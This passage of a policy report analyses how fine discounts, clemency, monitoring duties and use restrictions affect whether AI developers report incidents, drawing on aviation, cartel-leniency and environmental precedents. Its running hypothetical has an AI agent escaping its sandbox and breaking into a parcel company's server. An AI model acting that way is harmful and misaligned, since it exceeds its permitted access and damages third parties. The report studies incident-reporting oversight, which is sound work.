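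If the regulator will not pay, it has to change something other than the discount. With a full waiver for reporting, the detection probability would have to exceed 96%, or the total fine for a concealed incident would have to exceed $200 million. The other option is to reduce the follow-on costs of reporting. If a legal protection cut these to $10 million for a developer that reports, while a developer that conceals still faces $50 million, a fine discount of just over 60% would be enough. Nearly all of the improvement would come from the $40 million of protection, but a regulator usually cannot grant this because it does not control private lawsuits.

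A discount also has more effect when the fine is larger. If the fine were $300 million, about the EU maximum for a developer with $10 billion in turnover, and follow-on costs were the same $50 million, the discount would need to be just over 73%. A 75% discount could therefore persuade a developer to report in Europe but not in California. The developer would be no better off in Europe, since the incident would cost it about $125 million even after the discount, but silence would cost it $130 million on average.

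### A discount that may not come

These figures assume that the developer knows it will receive the discount. With clemency, an official decides whether to grant it after the developer has reported. If the developer puts the chance of a favourable decision at q, the expected discount is qd, which replaces d in the formula.

In the case that requires a 60% discount, an official who waives the whole fine half the time offers an average discount of only 50%, so the developer stays silent. If the chance of clemency is 75%, the discount must exceed 80%. If the chance is 60% or less, no discount is large enough. Arlen points out that US companies can't be certain what they would be fined whether or not they report, because judges have discretion over the fine in both cases.

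Discretion also removes one of the attractions of reporting. Kaplow and Shavell show that people who dislike risk gain from exchanging an uncertain penalty for a smaller certain one, so they may accept slightly less than the break-even discount. A fixed 80% discount on a $1 million fine offers that exchange, because a developer that reports knows it will pay $200,000. Suppose instead that an official waives the whole fine in 80% of cases and refuses any reduction in the rest. The average payment is still $200,000, but a developer that reports now has a 20% chance of paying $1 million. It would face the same chance if it stayed silent, so even a very cautious company has no reason to report.

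### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

The rival prediction at the start of this report was that a developer expecting a smaller fine would spend less on safety. Kaplow and Shavell's model shows when that happens. In it, people decide whether to commit a harmful act by comparing its benefit with the average penalty. An authority examines some of them at random and penalises those it finds responsible. Kaplow and Shavell then add an option to confess and pay a reduced penalty.

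Offenders confess if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the authority sets the two equal, offenders face the same average penalty as before, so the same people offend. But the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine the people who confessed.

A developer facing a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection expects silence to cost $200,000. If reporting reduces the fine to that same amount, the developer expects an escape to cost $200,000 with or without the discount when it decides how much to spend on its sandbox. A 90% discount would halve that cost and weaken deterrence. A 50% discount would leave deterrence unchanged, but only because no developer in this position would pay $500,000 to report when it expects silence to cost less.

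The reasoning still holds with follow-on costs. In the last row of the table, a developer that receives a full waiver still loses $500,000, the same as the average cost of silence. The waiver therefore doesn't reduce deterrence, although a regulator that looked only at its own fine would think it had removed deterrence entirely.

The model also understates the benefits of reporting AI incidents, because it counts only savings in enforcement and leaves out early repair and what other developers learn from a report. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added repair to the theory. A firm that reports a violation always cleans up, whereas a firm that hides one cleans up only if an authority catches it. If the developer in the parcel company example repairs its sandbox but doesn't report the break-in, the parcel company's password stays exposed. A report lets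 the company change the password and check its files. When early repair prevents a lot of harm, a discount larger than the break-even one may be worth the slightly weaker deterrence.

Kaplow and Shavell find that self-reporting may not be worthwhile if handling a report is expensive compared with an examination. At a detection probability of 20%, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as handling a report. They suggest that it may be best not to ask for reports of the least harmful acts. This is a reason for a regulator to limit reports of trivial sandbox escapes, although near misses can carry lessons that aren't in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

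### Checking the developers that confess to less

A developer can also report a serious incident as a minor one. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to acts of different severity and find that the authority should most often examine people who report nothing, less often examine those who confess to minor acts, and never examine those who confess to the worst act. Anyone it catches lying should pay the maximum penalty.

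Suppose the reduced fine is $50,000 for a minor incident and $200,000 for a serious one, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. The authority should examine 20% of developers that report nothing and about 16% of those that report a minor incident. A developer that reports a serious incident as minor then pays $50,000 and faces a 16% chance of paying another $950,000. It pays about $200,000 on average, the same as the fine for reporting the incident truthfully, so it gains nothing by lying.

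A regulator that stops asking questions once it has a report would therefore reward developers for understating what went wrong. In the parcel company example, the regulator should scrutinize a report that left out the dismissed alert almost as closely as it would a failure to report. That scrutiny has to cover the developer's own records.

### Incidents that leave no trace

A single detection probability also leaves out large differences between incidents. After an agent escapes, the developer can partly judge its chance of being caught by whether the agent crashed a server or only opened a directory. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* models offenders who privately learn their own chance of being caught and then decide whether to confess. In the simplest version of the model, the best discount for confessing is smaller when those chances vary more.

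A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A developer faces a $1 million fine for each incident that is discovered. Half of its incidents have a 10% chance of discovery and the other half have a 50% chance, so an unreported incident costs it $300,000 on average. A regulator that knows only the 30% average offers a 70% discount on the fine for reporting, expecting this to leave deterrence unchanged.

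The developer then reports the traceable incidents, because $300,000 is less than the $500,000 it would otherwise expect to pay. It hides the others, which cost it an average of $100,000 each. Its average cost across all incidents falls to $200,000, which weakens deterrence, and the regulator has reduced penalties in exchange for reports of the incidents it was most likely to discover anyway.

A 90% discount would bring in both kinds of report but cut the average cost to $100,000. Also raising the full fine to $3 million would restore the original $300,000. If the law does not allow that, the regulator has to choose between weaker deterrence and fewer reports of hidden incidents.

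The regulator could instead vary the penalty discount. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for a person who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one when they already have plenty. For AI incidents, this would favour a developer that reported an escape nobody else had noticed over one whose victim was already investigating. But the regulator would need to know what outsiders knew when the report arrived, and the developer would have a strong incentive to claim that they knew nothing.

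### The reason not to look

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer knows about its incident. But a developer that expects this knowledge to cost it money might not look for incidents. Arlen and Kraakman develop this argument, which Arlen made earlier in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring lowers a company's expected fines by preventing some misconduct, but raises them by making the authorities more likely to learn of the misconduct that still happens.

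In Arlen and Kraakman's example, a company that does not monitor its staff has five violations, each with a one in five chance of detection. With monitoring it has only three, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. At a fine of $1 million per violation, the company expects to pay $1 million without monitoring and $1.5 million with it, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine does not make monitoring worthwhile, because it raises both expected totals in proportion. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but they expect the analysis to apply, with some changes, to unintentional harm. A developer deciding whether to monitor its AI agents faces much the same choice.

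A discount can change that choice, but it has to be larger than the discount needed to get known incidents reported. Suppose monitoring costs $100,000. Once the company has found its three violations, any discount above 50% makes reporting them cheaper than hiding them. But at 50%, three reports cost $1.5 million, compared with the $1 million the company would have paid if it hadn't looked. Monitoring becomes cheaper than not looking only when the discount exceeds 70%.

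Fines for concealment can make the problem worse by giving developers a reason not to look for incidents, because a company cannot conceal what it does not know. In the earlier example of a single incident with a $1 million fine, a 20% chance of detection, a further $1 million fine for concealment and no follow-on costs, a 70% discount means that a developer that knows about the incident pays $300,000 if it reports and an average of $400,000 if it hides it. A developer that never opened the logs pays an average of only $200,000, because it does not risk the concealment fine.

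To remove that reason, the discount would have to reach 80%, or 100% if follow-on costs were a quarter of the fine. These figures leave out the benefits of looking, such as finding a flaw before it causes a worse incident. For many developers, those benefits may be larger than any fine.

There is evidence of similar behaviour in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) traces lawyers' dominant role in responding to breaches partly to their supposed ability to keep the findings confidential. After a court ordered the bank Capital One to give its forensic report on a 2019 data theft to customers who were suing it, lawyers became stricter about limiting outside investigators' written reports and recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Some lawyers told the researchers that they tried to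 prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. The research relied on interviews, so it does not show how common this is. The companies involved were mostly victims of attacks, and a developer whose own agent carried out an attack has more to fear from a written record.

Experts disagree about whether liability encourages AI developers to investigate risks or discourages them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a direct financial reason to identify risks and test for them before release. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

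Liability can encourage some kinds of safety work and discourage others. Arlen and Kraakman separate measures that prevent misconduct from measures that expose it. A stronger sandbox prevents escapes without making the remaining ones easier to prove, so liability encourages a developer to build one. Reading old logs creates evidence about past escapes, so liability can discourage it. Testing before release can prevent harm, but it also leaves a record of what the developer knew.

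One solution is to penalise developers that fail to monitor for incidents, and to exempt those that monitor properly, so that finding an incident doesn't expose them to a fine. But a full exemption would let a company avoid paying for the harm it causes, and it might then take on too much risky work. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report, but with a substantial fine even for those that do all three.

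A duty to monitor requires an authority to judge what monitoring is adequate. Arlen and Kraakman warn that courts find this hardest where an industry has no standard method and where monitoring depends more on human effort than on equipment. An inspector could fairly easily check whether monitoring software ran on every test, but would find it harder to judge whether an engineer took an alert seriously enough. Arlen and Kraakman still prefer a badly defined duty to none, because it will produce some monitoring, while a fine for every incident may produce none. Ramakrishnan goes further and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate.

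### Leaks, logs and reputation

A developer's own staff can make an incident much more likely to come out than it would be through outsiders alone. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an incident, and each of ten employees who know about it has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. The chance that it comes out is then about 52%. If concealment adds a second fine equal to the first and there are no follow-on costs, silence costs slightly more on average than the single fine for reporting, so the developer should report even without a discount.

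Leaks do much less to encourage reporting when follow-on costs far exceed the fine. In the case with a $1 million fine and $50 million of follow-on costs, a 52% chance of exposure raises the average cost of silence to about $27 million, still far less than the $50 million cost of reporting. The developer may also respond to the risk of a leak by telling fewer people, which makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer engineers to fix the problem. Arlen and Kraakman mention laws that pay employees for reporting corporate wrongdoing or hold managers personally liable for staying silent. Such laws make it riskier for a company to rely on a few people keeping quiet.

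Poor records lower the chance of detection if an authority can find nothing without the developer's logs. If it examines 20% of developers but misses half of their incidents because records are missing, the chance of detection is 10%. With no other costs, the discount then has to exceed 90%. Logs may also be the only proof that managers knew. If the authority can prove concealment in only half of the hidden incidents it uncovers, the 60% threshold in the table rises to 70%. A duty to keep logs and open them to inspectors would therefore make any discount more effective, though it would not force the developer to read them.

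Concern for its reputation could give a developer a reason to report if customers and investors forgive developers that confess and punish those that hide incidents. Exposure would then lead to higher costs from lawsuits and lost business than reporting would. With a 20% chance of detection, a full waiver and confession costs of $50 million, those exposure costs would have to reach about $248 million before reporting became cheaper than silence. If customers barely react to a confession and it costs the developer $1 million, the exposure costs would have to reach only about $3 million.

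However, a good reputation for reporting is hard to verify. Arlen and Kraakman point out that employees who see their company report some violations cannot tell whether it reports all of them unless they know how many it has found. Customers and regulators have the same problem with an AI developer.

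## Whether protection from punishment raises safety reporting

For more than half a century, aviation regulators have experimented with waiving penalties in exchange for information. People in aviation have reported far more of their mistakes when they were protected from punishment and trusted whoever received the report. This is weaker evidence of how companies behave, and it doesn't show that the extra reports reduced accidents.

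### An immunity that ended

On 1 January 1968, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped penalising pilots and other licensed staff for violating federal aviation rules in near midair collisions that they reported. According to the agency's official chronology, quoted in Brown's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the FAA ended the policy on 31 December 1971 because later reports had only confirmed what it learned in the first year.

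Pilots could still report near collisions, and the FAA promised in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) to respond with "positive" rather than disciplinary action, but it no longer guaranteed immunity. Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that the volume of reports "fell dramatically" and that the FAA abandoned the programme because it received too few to be useful.

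This is the closest to a direct test of removing immunity, but it is weak evidence. Eisenbraun gives no counts, and he says the immunity ended after about a year, when it lasted four. He relied on testimony from a congressional hearing where aviation groups were fighting to keep a later immunity.

Britain declined to run the same experiment. In May 1971, the MP Norman Tebbit asked for a trial period in which nobody who reported an "air miss" would be disciplined (Hansard, 1971). The minister, Anthony Grant, refused because he saw no evidence that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit replied that air traffic controllers had told him it did. Grant's lack of evidence proved little, since there would be no record of reports that pilots were too afraid to file. The practice later changed, and Paylor (2007) described non-punitive reporting as a cornerstone of safety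 in British air traffic control.

### Why NASA collects the reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews but not its competitors, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

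The FAA responded in 1975 with a programme that waived discipline for people who promptly reported a safety problem, and for others involved in it. The waiver excluded crimes, accidents, reckless operation, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. After six months the programme had received no reports, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. According to Eisenbraun, many in aviation also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from its earlier study of near collisions.

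The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports, because NASA does aviation research but cannot punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of its results.

The immunity had barely changed, so it cannot explain the jump in reports. The switch to NASA as collector probably can, although pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the NASA version after the FAA promised to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database. William Reynard, the system's director, later wrote that a reporting system might succeed without a waiver of penalties, but that restricting how the reports could be used was essential (Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*).

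### What a pilot gets for reporting

Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude by mistake and decides to report it:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, on a form with a detachable strip for contact details.
2. NASA's staff check whether the account describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the Justice Department or to accident investigators, and to the FAA, with the pilot's name attached.
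3. Otherwise, an analyst may telephone the pilot for more detail, and then removes the strip and anything else that identifies the people involved.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy.
5. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and adds the anonymous account to a database that researchers search for patterns.

The pilot now has two protections. One is a use restriction: the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The other is a waiver of the penalty, which matters if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip and avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for the waiver:

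- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have

The FAA can still record a violation, and the pilot would then lose access to the waiver for five years. A pilot can read these conditions before deciding whether to report, unlike a prisoner hoping for special remission. The strip also lets the pilot prove that a report exists without NASA revealing anything. According to the FAA, NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality.

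### How much immunity the system needed

Under the original, more generous waiver, one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident, and a previous violation did not disqualify anyone. In 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver while keeping reports anonymous. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but had been unable to take another 116 because of the immunity. He also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

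John Burton, the congressman who chaired the hearings, replied that about 28% of the actions had stopped on administrative grounds, because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. NASA staff examined about 3,300 FAA queries and found a matching report for only 175. Aviation groups admitted that some pilots abused the waiver but thought the information was worth the abuse.

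The two sides compromised. Since July 1979, the waiver has protected only the person who files the report, and only if that person has no recent violation. Supporters of the original rule had feared that reporting would fall sharply, but it increased. NASA had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change. Reynard counted over 297,000 in a little more than 19 years, an average of about 15,000 a year, and *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, gives the current figure as more than 10,000 a month.

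This growth in reports shows that the system could survive with a narrower waiver, but it does not measure how candid people became. The count may also have risen because air traffic grew and because airlines can now send NASA copies of reports that their staff have already filed internally. The compromise itself may have added reports, since two pilots on the same flight must each file one to be protected.

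### Denmark's two changes at once

Before 2001, Danish pilots who reported a safety problem risked prosecution or seeing their report in the press. A law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory for pilots, controllers and others in aviation, but barred the authorities from disclosing reports or prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. The law also made it an offence to breach a report's confidentiality, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The system covers events that may have affected safety but did not result in an accident or incident as the rules define them, so it excludes the worst events.

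Denmark presented the first results of its reporting system to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Pilots' reports of operational problems had risen by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, in a country with a little over 6,000 licence holders. About 24% of the reports, or nearly 870, concerned air traffic control. Denmark gave no earlier count for these, but said a substantial number were of a type that had previously gone unreported.

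The law introduced a duty to report and protection from punishment on the same day, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed. The reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway, and the authority and air traffic services acted on them, but Denmark did not say whether accidents fell.

### Doctors and the courts

Doctors worry about lawsuits as well as discipline, which makes them a closer match for AI developers. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, through which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Patients could still sue, but they could not demand the doctor's report as evidence.

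The survey measured what doctors said they would do, not what they did. It tested a general promise of protection, without the exclusions for crimes or serious harm that a real scheme would probably need. It also cannot show whether more reports would lead to fewer injured patients.

### Whether flying became safer

Some reports have clearly led to repairs. Eisenbraun describes a case in which controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. The change may have prevented a crash, but prevented crashes can't be counted. At the time, Bond said that his FAA regional directors unanimously thought the system had provided no significant data they didn't already have, though he was trying to cut back the immunity when he said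 it.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, recounts how the FAA cited a decline in near-collision reports as evidence that flying had stayed safe after the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981. A consumer group then discovered that many reports had never reached the FAA's database. The agency raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Reports rose every year after 1982, yet 1985 had the second-lowest number of midair collisions in 20 years. The FAA said there was no statistical correlation between near-collision reports and midair collisions.

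Near-miss reports can also direct attention to the wrong places. In the FAA's study of the 1968 reports, most of the hazardous near misses happened in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. But accident investigators found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Reports of AI incidents could also be skewed, because the developers that monitor their agents most closely will find the most to report and might then look more dangerous than developers that rarely check.

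### Pilots and AI developers

Wei and Heim call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting, but they doubt that it suits AI. They examined nine industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. A voluntary system meant for learning fails if its reports go straight to an agency that can fine the people who submit them. American aviation divides the work among NASA, which collects voluntary reports, the FAA, which punishes violations, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

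*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reports from liability under the EU AI Act and create independent investigators. California has no such separation, since its attorney general can see developers' reports.

Developers would have one less reason to stay silent if the body that collects their incident reports were separate from the one that punishes them. But NASA told government reviewers that its aviation safety reports come "from individuals and not business entities", and a pilot's position differs from a developer's in several ways.

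A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears a fine or a suspended licence. Reynard notes that the vast majority of aviation incidents create no legal liability, so the FAA's promise not to punish pilots who report removes most of the deterrent to reporting. A developer granted clemency would still face other consequences of reporting, such as legal liability.

A pilot who stays silent also risks being reported by a colleague or controller. Bond said that an observer or third party reported six in ten incidents involving human error. Since 1979, a report by someone else has given the pilot no protection. When an AI agent escapes, there may be no outside witness to report it.

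It is much easier to keep one pilot among thousands anonymous than one of a handful of frontier developers. NASA can delete the airline's name from a pilot's report about a misread altitude, and the report is still useful. Readers of a report about an AI agent could probably guess the company if the report identified the model, the test and the victim, but other developers might learn little without those details.

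Although there are few frontier developers, OpenAI's 80 or more incidents suggest that they could supply enough cases to reveal patterns. But the data would have a large gap if even one of them refused to take part. Most American railway companies stayed out of a similar system, which their regulator copied from aviation and, as in aviation, had NASA run. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and that some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

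Wei and Heim expect similar trouble with AI developers, which compete hard and dislike sharing technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The FAA also built a close relationship with airlines to make voluntary reporting work. A regulator that became as close to AI developers might start to serve the developers' interests.

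The conditions of the pilots' waiver would also work differently for AI. Prosecutors might regard the agent's break-in to the parcel company's server as a crime, and they would then receive the report with the developer's name attached. A developer with frequent incidents would lose the waiver for five years after the first official finding against it. The deadline would suit AI better because it runs from when the reporter should have known about the incident. A developer that left its logs unread for months could miss the deadline and lose protection.

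### When airlines report themselves

American aviation has a separate programme for companies, in which an airline can avoid penalties by disclosing its own violations to the FAA. The FAA both receives the disclosures and forgives the violations. The disclosures range from minor infractions to major violations, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's audit *FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014).

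Protection for self-reporting can go wrong, as it did at Southwest Airlines. DOT OIG's *OIG Statement on SWA* describes how an FAA supervisor encouraged the airline to disclose that it had violated a mandatory safety order. The FAA accepted the disclosure even though it had already accepted several disclosures of such violations, which should have made it ask whether the airline was fixing the underlying problem. Southwest said it was now complying, which would have required inspecting or grounding the affected aircraft, but it kept flying them. Its officials said the supervisor had given them verbal permission.

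The problem recurred at the FAA office overseeing Southwest, which the Department of Transportation later found had wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019. Strict exclusions do little if the official who applies them is too close to the company. Whistleblowers exposed these failures, so they don't show how well the programme works for most airlines, but they are a warning for an industry with only a few large companies to supervise.

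Wei and Heim's evidence on companies mostly concerns legal duties to report, not protection from punishment. They cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to. After some states made their breach-reporting laws stricter by closing the encryption loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. That is closer to evidence of reduced harm than anything from the aviation programmes.

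The pilots' system might work better for a developer's employees than for the developer itself. An engineer who read the logs could tell a neutral body about the escape, as a pilot tells NASA. A waiver of government penalties would mean little to the engineer, who would not pay the fine. Confidentiality would matter a great deal, because the likely punishment is losing the job, but it would be hard to guarantee. If only three people had opened the logs, their employer could work out who had sent an unsigned report.

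## Whether penalty discounts make companies confess

Authorities that police price-fixing, pollution and corporate crime offer companies lower penalties for confessing. Some of these offers have led to many more reports. There is less evidence that companies reported their most serious violations, and even less that they later committed fewer violations. The offers have had the best results with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. But a cartel member may confess because another member could do so first, a reason that an AI developer usually lacks.

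### Automatic immunity for cartel members

The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department has offered leniency to cartel members since 1978. At first, a company that confessed before an investigation began could escape prosecution altogether, but officials had substantial discretion to refuse. Hammond (2002), in *Status Report*, lists three changes that the Division made in August 1993:

- immunity became automatic for the first company to confess, provided no investigation had begun
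- the first company could still receive immunity after an investigation had begun
- directors, officers and employees who co-operated escaped prosecution too

About one company a year applied under the old rules, compared with more than one a month under the new ones. In *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, Hammond (2004), then the Division's director of criminal enforcement, put the new rate at nearly 20 times the old one. The earlier version, which left officials more discretion, had not uncovered a single international cartel, and he wrote that it "simply did not work".

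The Division offered full immunity from prosecution both before and after 1993, but companies became more confident of getting it after the change. The rise in applications fits the theory that companies value a certain discount more than an uncertain one, which bears directly on clemency.

We can't conclude from the figures that certainty alone caused the rise, because the Division made all three changes at once. Protecting executives from prison may have mattered as much, since executives often decide whether the company confesses. American criminal enforcement against cartels was also increasing at the time, according to Lapenta (2023) in *The future of leniency programmes*, a paper for the OECD. Hammond also had reason to promote the programme. One speaker in a discussion summarised in OECD (2023) thought the US government had at first oversold the benefits of leniency to foreign authorities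 and companies.

Many of the confessions did concern serious offences. Between 1997 and 2004, American courts fined companies more than $2.5 billion for antitrust crimes, and leniency applicants had helped with the investigations behind over 90% of that total. In the best-known case, the French company Rhône-Poulenc helped expose a worldwide vitamin cartel and paid no criminal fine, while two other members, F. Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, paid $500 million and $225 million. But Rhône-Poulenc came forward only after the Division had spent more than two years investigating the vitamin industry and had found price-fixing in several smaller markets.

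Hammond thought that automatic immunity works only if companies also face severe penalties and a real risk of detection. American companies that failed to co-operate in time often paid 30% or more of the revenue they had earned from the price-fixed product during the cartel. California's maximum fine for one violation of its AI law is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Harsher penalties do not always bring more confessions. Lapenta reports that Australia received fewer leniency applications in the four years after it introduced prison sentences for cartel offences in 2009. Cartel members with more to lose may have tried harder to keep one another from confessing.

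The Division also gives credit across cases. A company under investigation for one cartel can confess to a second, receive immunity for that one and pay a smaller fine for the first. A company that knows about a second cartel and keeps quiet risks a heavier penalty if investigators find it. Hoechst, a chemicals company, kept quiet and paid $12 million over a cartel that affected $17 million of its sales, but it would have paid nothing if it had confessed when it had the chance.

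Credit of this kind has the same weakness that John Haase and Paul Bennett exploited with their planted guns. In theory, a company could set up a cartel in a minor product so that it had something to confess if investigators came near a more valuable cartel.

### Whether fewer cartels formed

Nobody can count hidden cartels, so economists have to infer whether leniency deters them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used every indictment and information report that American authorities issued in criminal cartel cases over 20 years. He modeled how cartel discoveries should change if leniency improves detection and deterrence, and compared the model with actual discoveries around 1993.

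According to Lapenta, discoveries rose immediately after the change and then quickly fell to their earlier level. Miller took the rise as a sign of better detection and the fall as a sign of deterrence. The results held when he controlled for the state of the economy, the Division's budget and the size of fines.

Suppose 100 cartels are operating and the authority finds 10% of them each year. If leniency doubles the detection rate to 20%, the authority finds 20 in the first year. If discoveries later return to 10 a year at the same detection rate, only 50 cartels are still operating. Some of that fall could come from companies forming fewer cartels, and some from the authority breaking them up sooner. Miller needs his model to separate the two effects, and he also has to assume that the cartels the authority found were like those it missed.

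Europe's experience was less encouraging. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) cites research by Brenner that found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996. Hammond counted early European leniency among the programmes that failed because companies could not predict how officials would treat them. This unpredictability would explain the difference from the United States, but the two systems differed in many other ways. For example, EU cartel cases did not carry prison sentences.

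Lapenta describes a model by Harrington and Chang in which leniency reduces the number of cartels as long as the authority keeps looking for them by other means. If handling confessions takes so much staff time that the authority stops looking, leniency can increase the number of cartels. An AI regulator with few staff and a steady supply of self-reports would face the same risk.

### A cartel in the laboratory

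An experiment can measure collusion that would stay hidden in real markets. Bigoni and colleagues recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome in 2007 to play companies in two-company markets. Each company earned 100 points a round if both competed normally, and 180 if both charged the price that maximized their joint profit. But a player who agreed to that price and then undercut it could earn 296, leaving the other with 20.

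Players who chose to discuss prices counted as a cartel. Under three of the four main sets of rules, an authority had a 10% chance each round of discovering a cartel and fining each member 200 points. Players could also report their own cartel. Without leniency, a player who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing. Under the third set of rules, that player also received the other player's fine as a reward.

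| Rules | Share of pairs in a cartel | Chance per round that a member reported an existing cartel |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 96% | Reporting not possible |
| Fines without leniency | 58% | 9% |
| Fines with leniency | 26% | 51% |
| Fines, leniency and a reward | 23% | 94% |

Leniency produced more reports and fewer cartels, but the cartels that survived were more stable, and average prices didn't fall below those in the game with no enforcement. Only the reward brought prices down to the competitive level. A regulator that measured success by the number of cartels would have declared it well before customers benefited. AI incidents could follow the same pattern, with fewer escapes but as much total harm.

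Some players also formed a cartel just to report it and collect the other player's fine as a reward. Most of the cartels that still appeared under those rules were of this kind.

The main weakness is that the players were students who earned about €25 each. They could not go to prison or lose customers, and the fine was the same regardless of how long the cartel had lasted or how much it had made. The experiment is better evidence of how the incentives work than of how large their effects would be in a real company.

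### Why applications later fell

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta. They have since partly recovered. OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016, but the number fell by 20% in 2024. The OECD's published yearly changes, which exclude the United States, combine to a fall of about 37% from 2015 to 2024.

Private lawsuits are a leading possible explanation for the fall in leniency applications. A company with immunity from fines can still owe compensation to customers who paid the cartel's inflated prices. It may even be the easiest member to sue, because it has little reason to appeal the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it first. Applications to the European Commission fell noticeably from 2014, the year of an EU directive on damages claims. Mondaq's *The European Commission's Cartel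 Enforcement Policy and Practice* considers the directive and the growth in lawsuits a more likely explanation than better behaviour by companies.

Damages claims probably discourage confessions, but the data don't show by how much. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently introduced private damages claims. Leniency applications fell in most of them afterwards, but in some the decline had begun earlier. Applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages had not recently changed. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues, which Lapenta also describes, players applied for leniency less often when they could face damages claims, but the difference was not statistically significant.

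Authorities may also have come to depend too heavily on confessions. All but two of the investigations behind the European Commission's cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017 began with a company seeking immunity. Companies have little reason to confess if they think the Commission finds only the cartels that companies report. Applications may also have fallen because there are fewer cartels to report, and the number of applications alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

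Legislators have tried to protect companies that confess from some of the cost of lawsuits. American law limits a successful leniency applicant's liability to the actual damage, while other cartel members can owe three times as much. In the EU, courts cannot order an applicant to hand over its leniency statement to the people suing it, and the applicant normally pays only for harm to its own direct and indirect customers. None of the AI reporting laws includes a use restriction that binds civil courts, as the EU's ban on handing over the statement does.

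Some economists would go further and exempt the applicant from damages completely, leaving the other cartel members to compensate the victims. That works for a cartel because the other members are also liable. But if an AI developer's agent broke into a parcel company's server and the developer was exempt from damages, the parcel company might have nobody to sue.

### Discounts for polluters

Companies that pollute usually break the law on their own, as a developer does. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has an Audit Policy that reduces their fines if they find, disclose and fix their own violations. An environmental fine normally has one part for the gravity of the violation and another that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy removes the whole of the first part if the company meets nine conditions:

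- it found the violation through an audit or a compliance system
- it did not find it through monitoring that the law required
- it told the EPA in writing within 21 days
- it did so before a regulator would probably have found out
- it corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days
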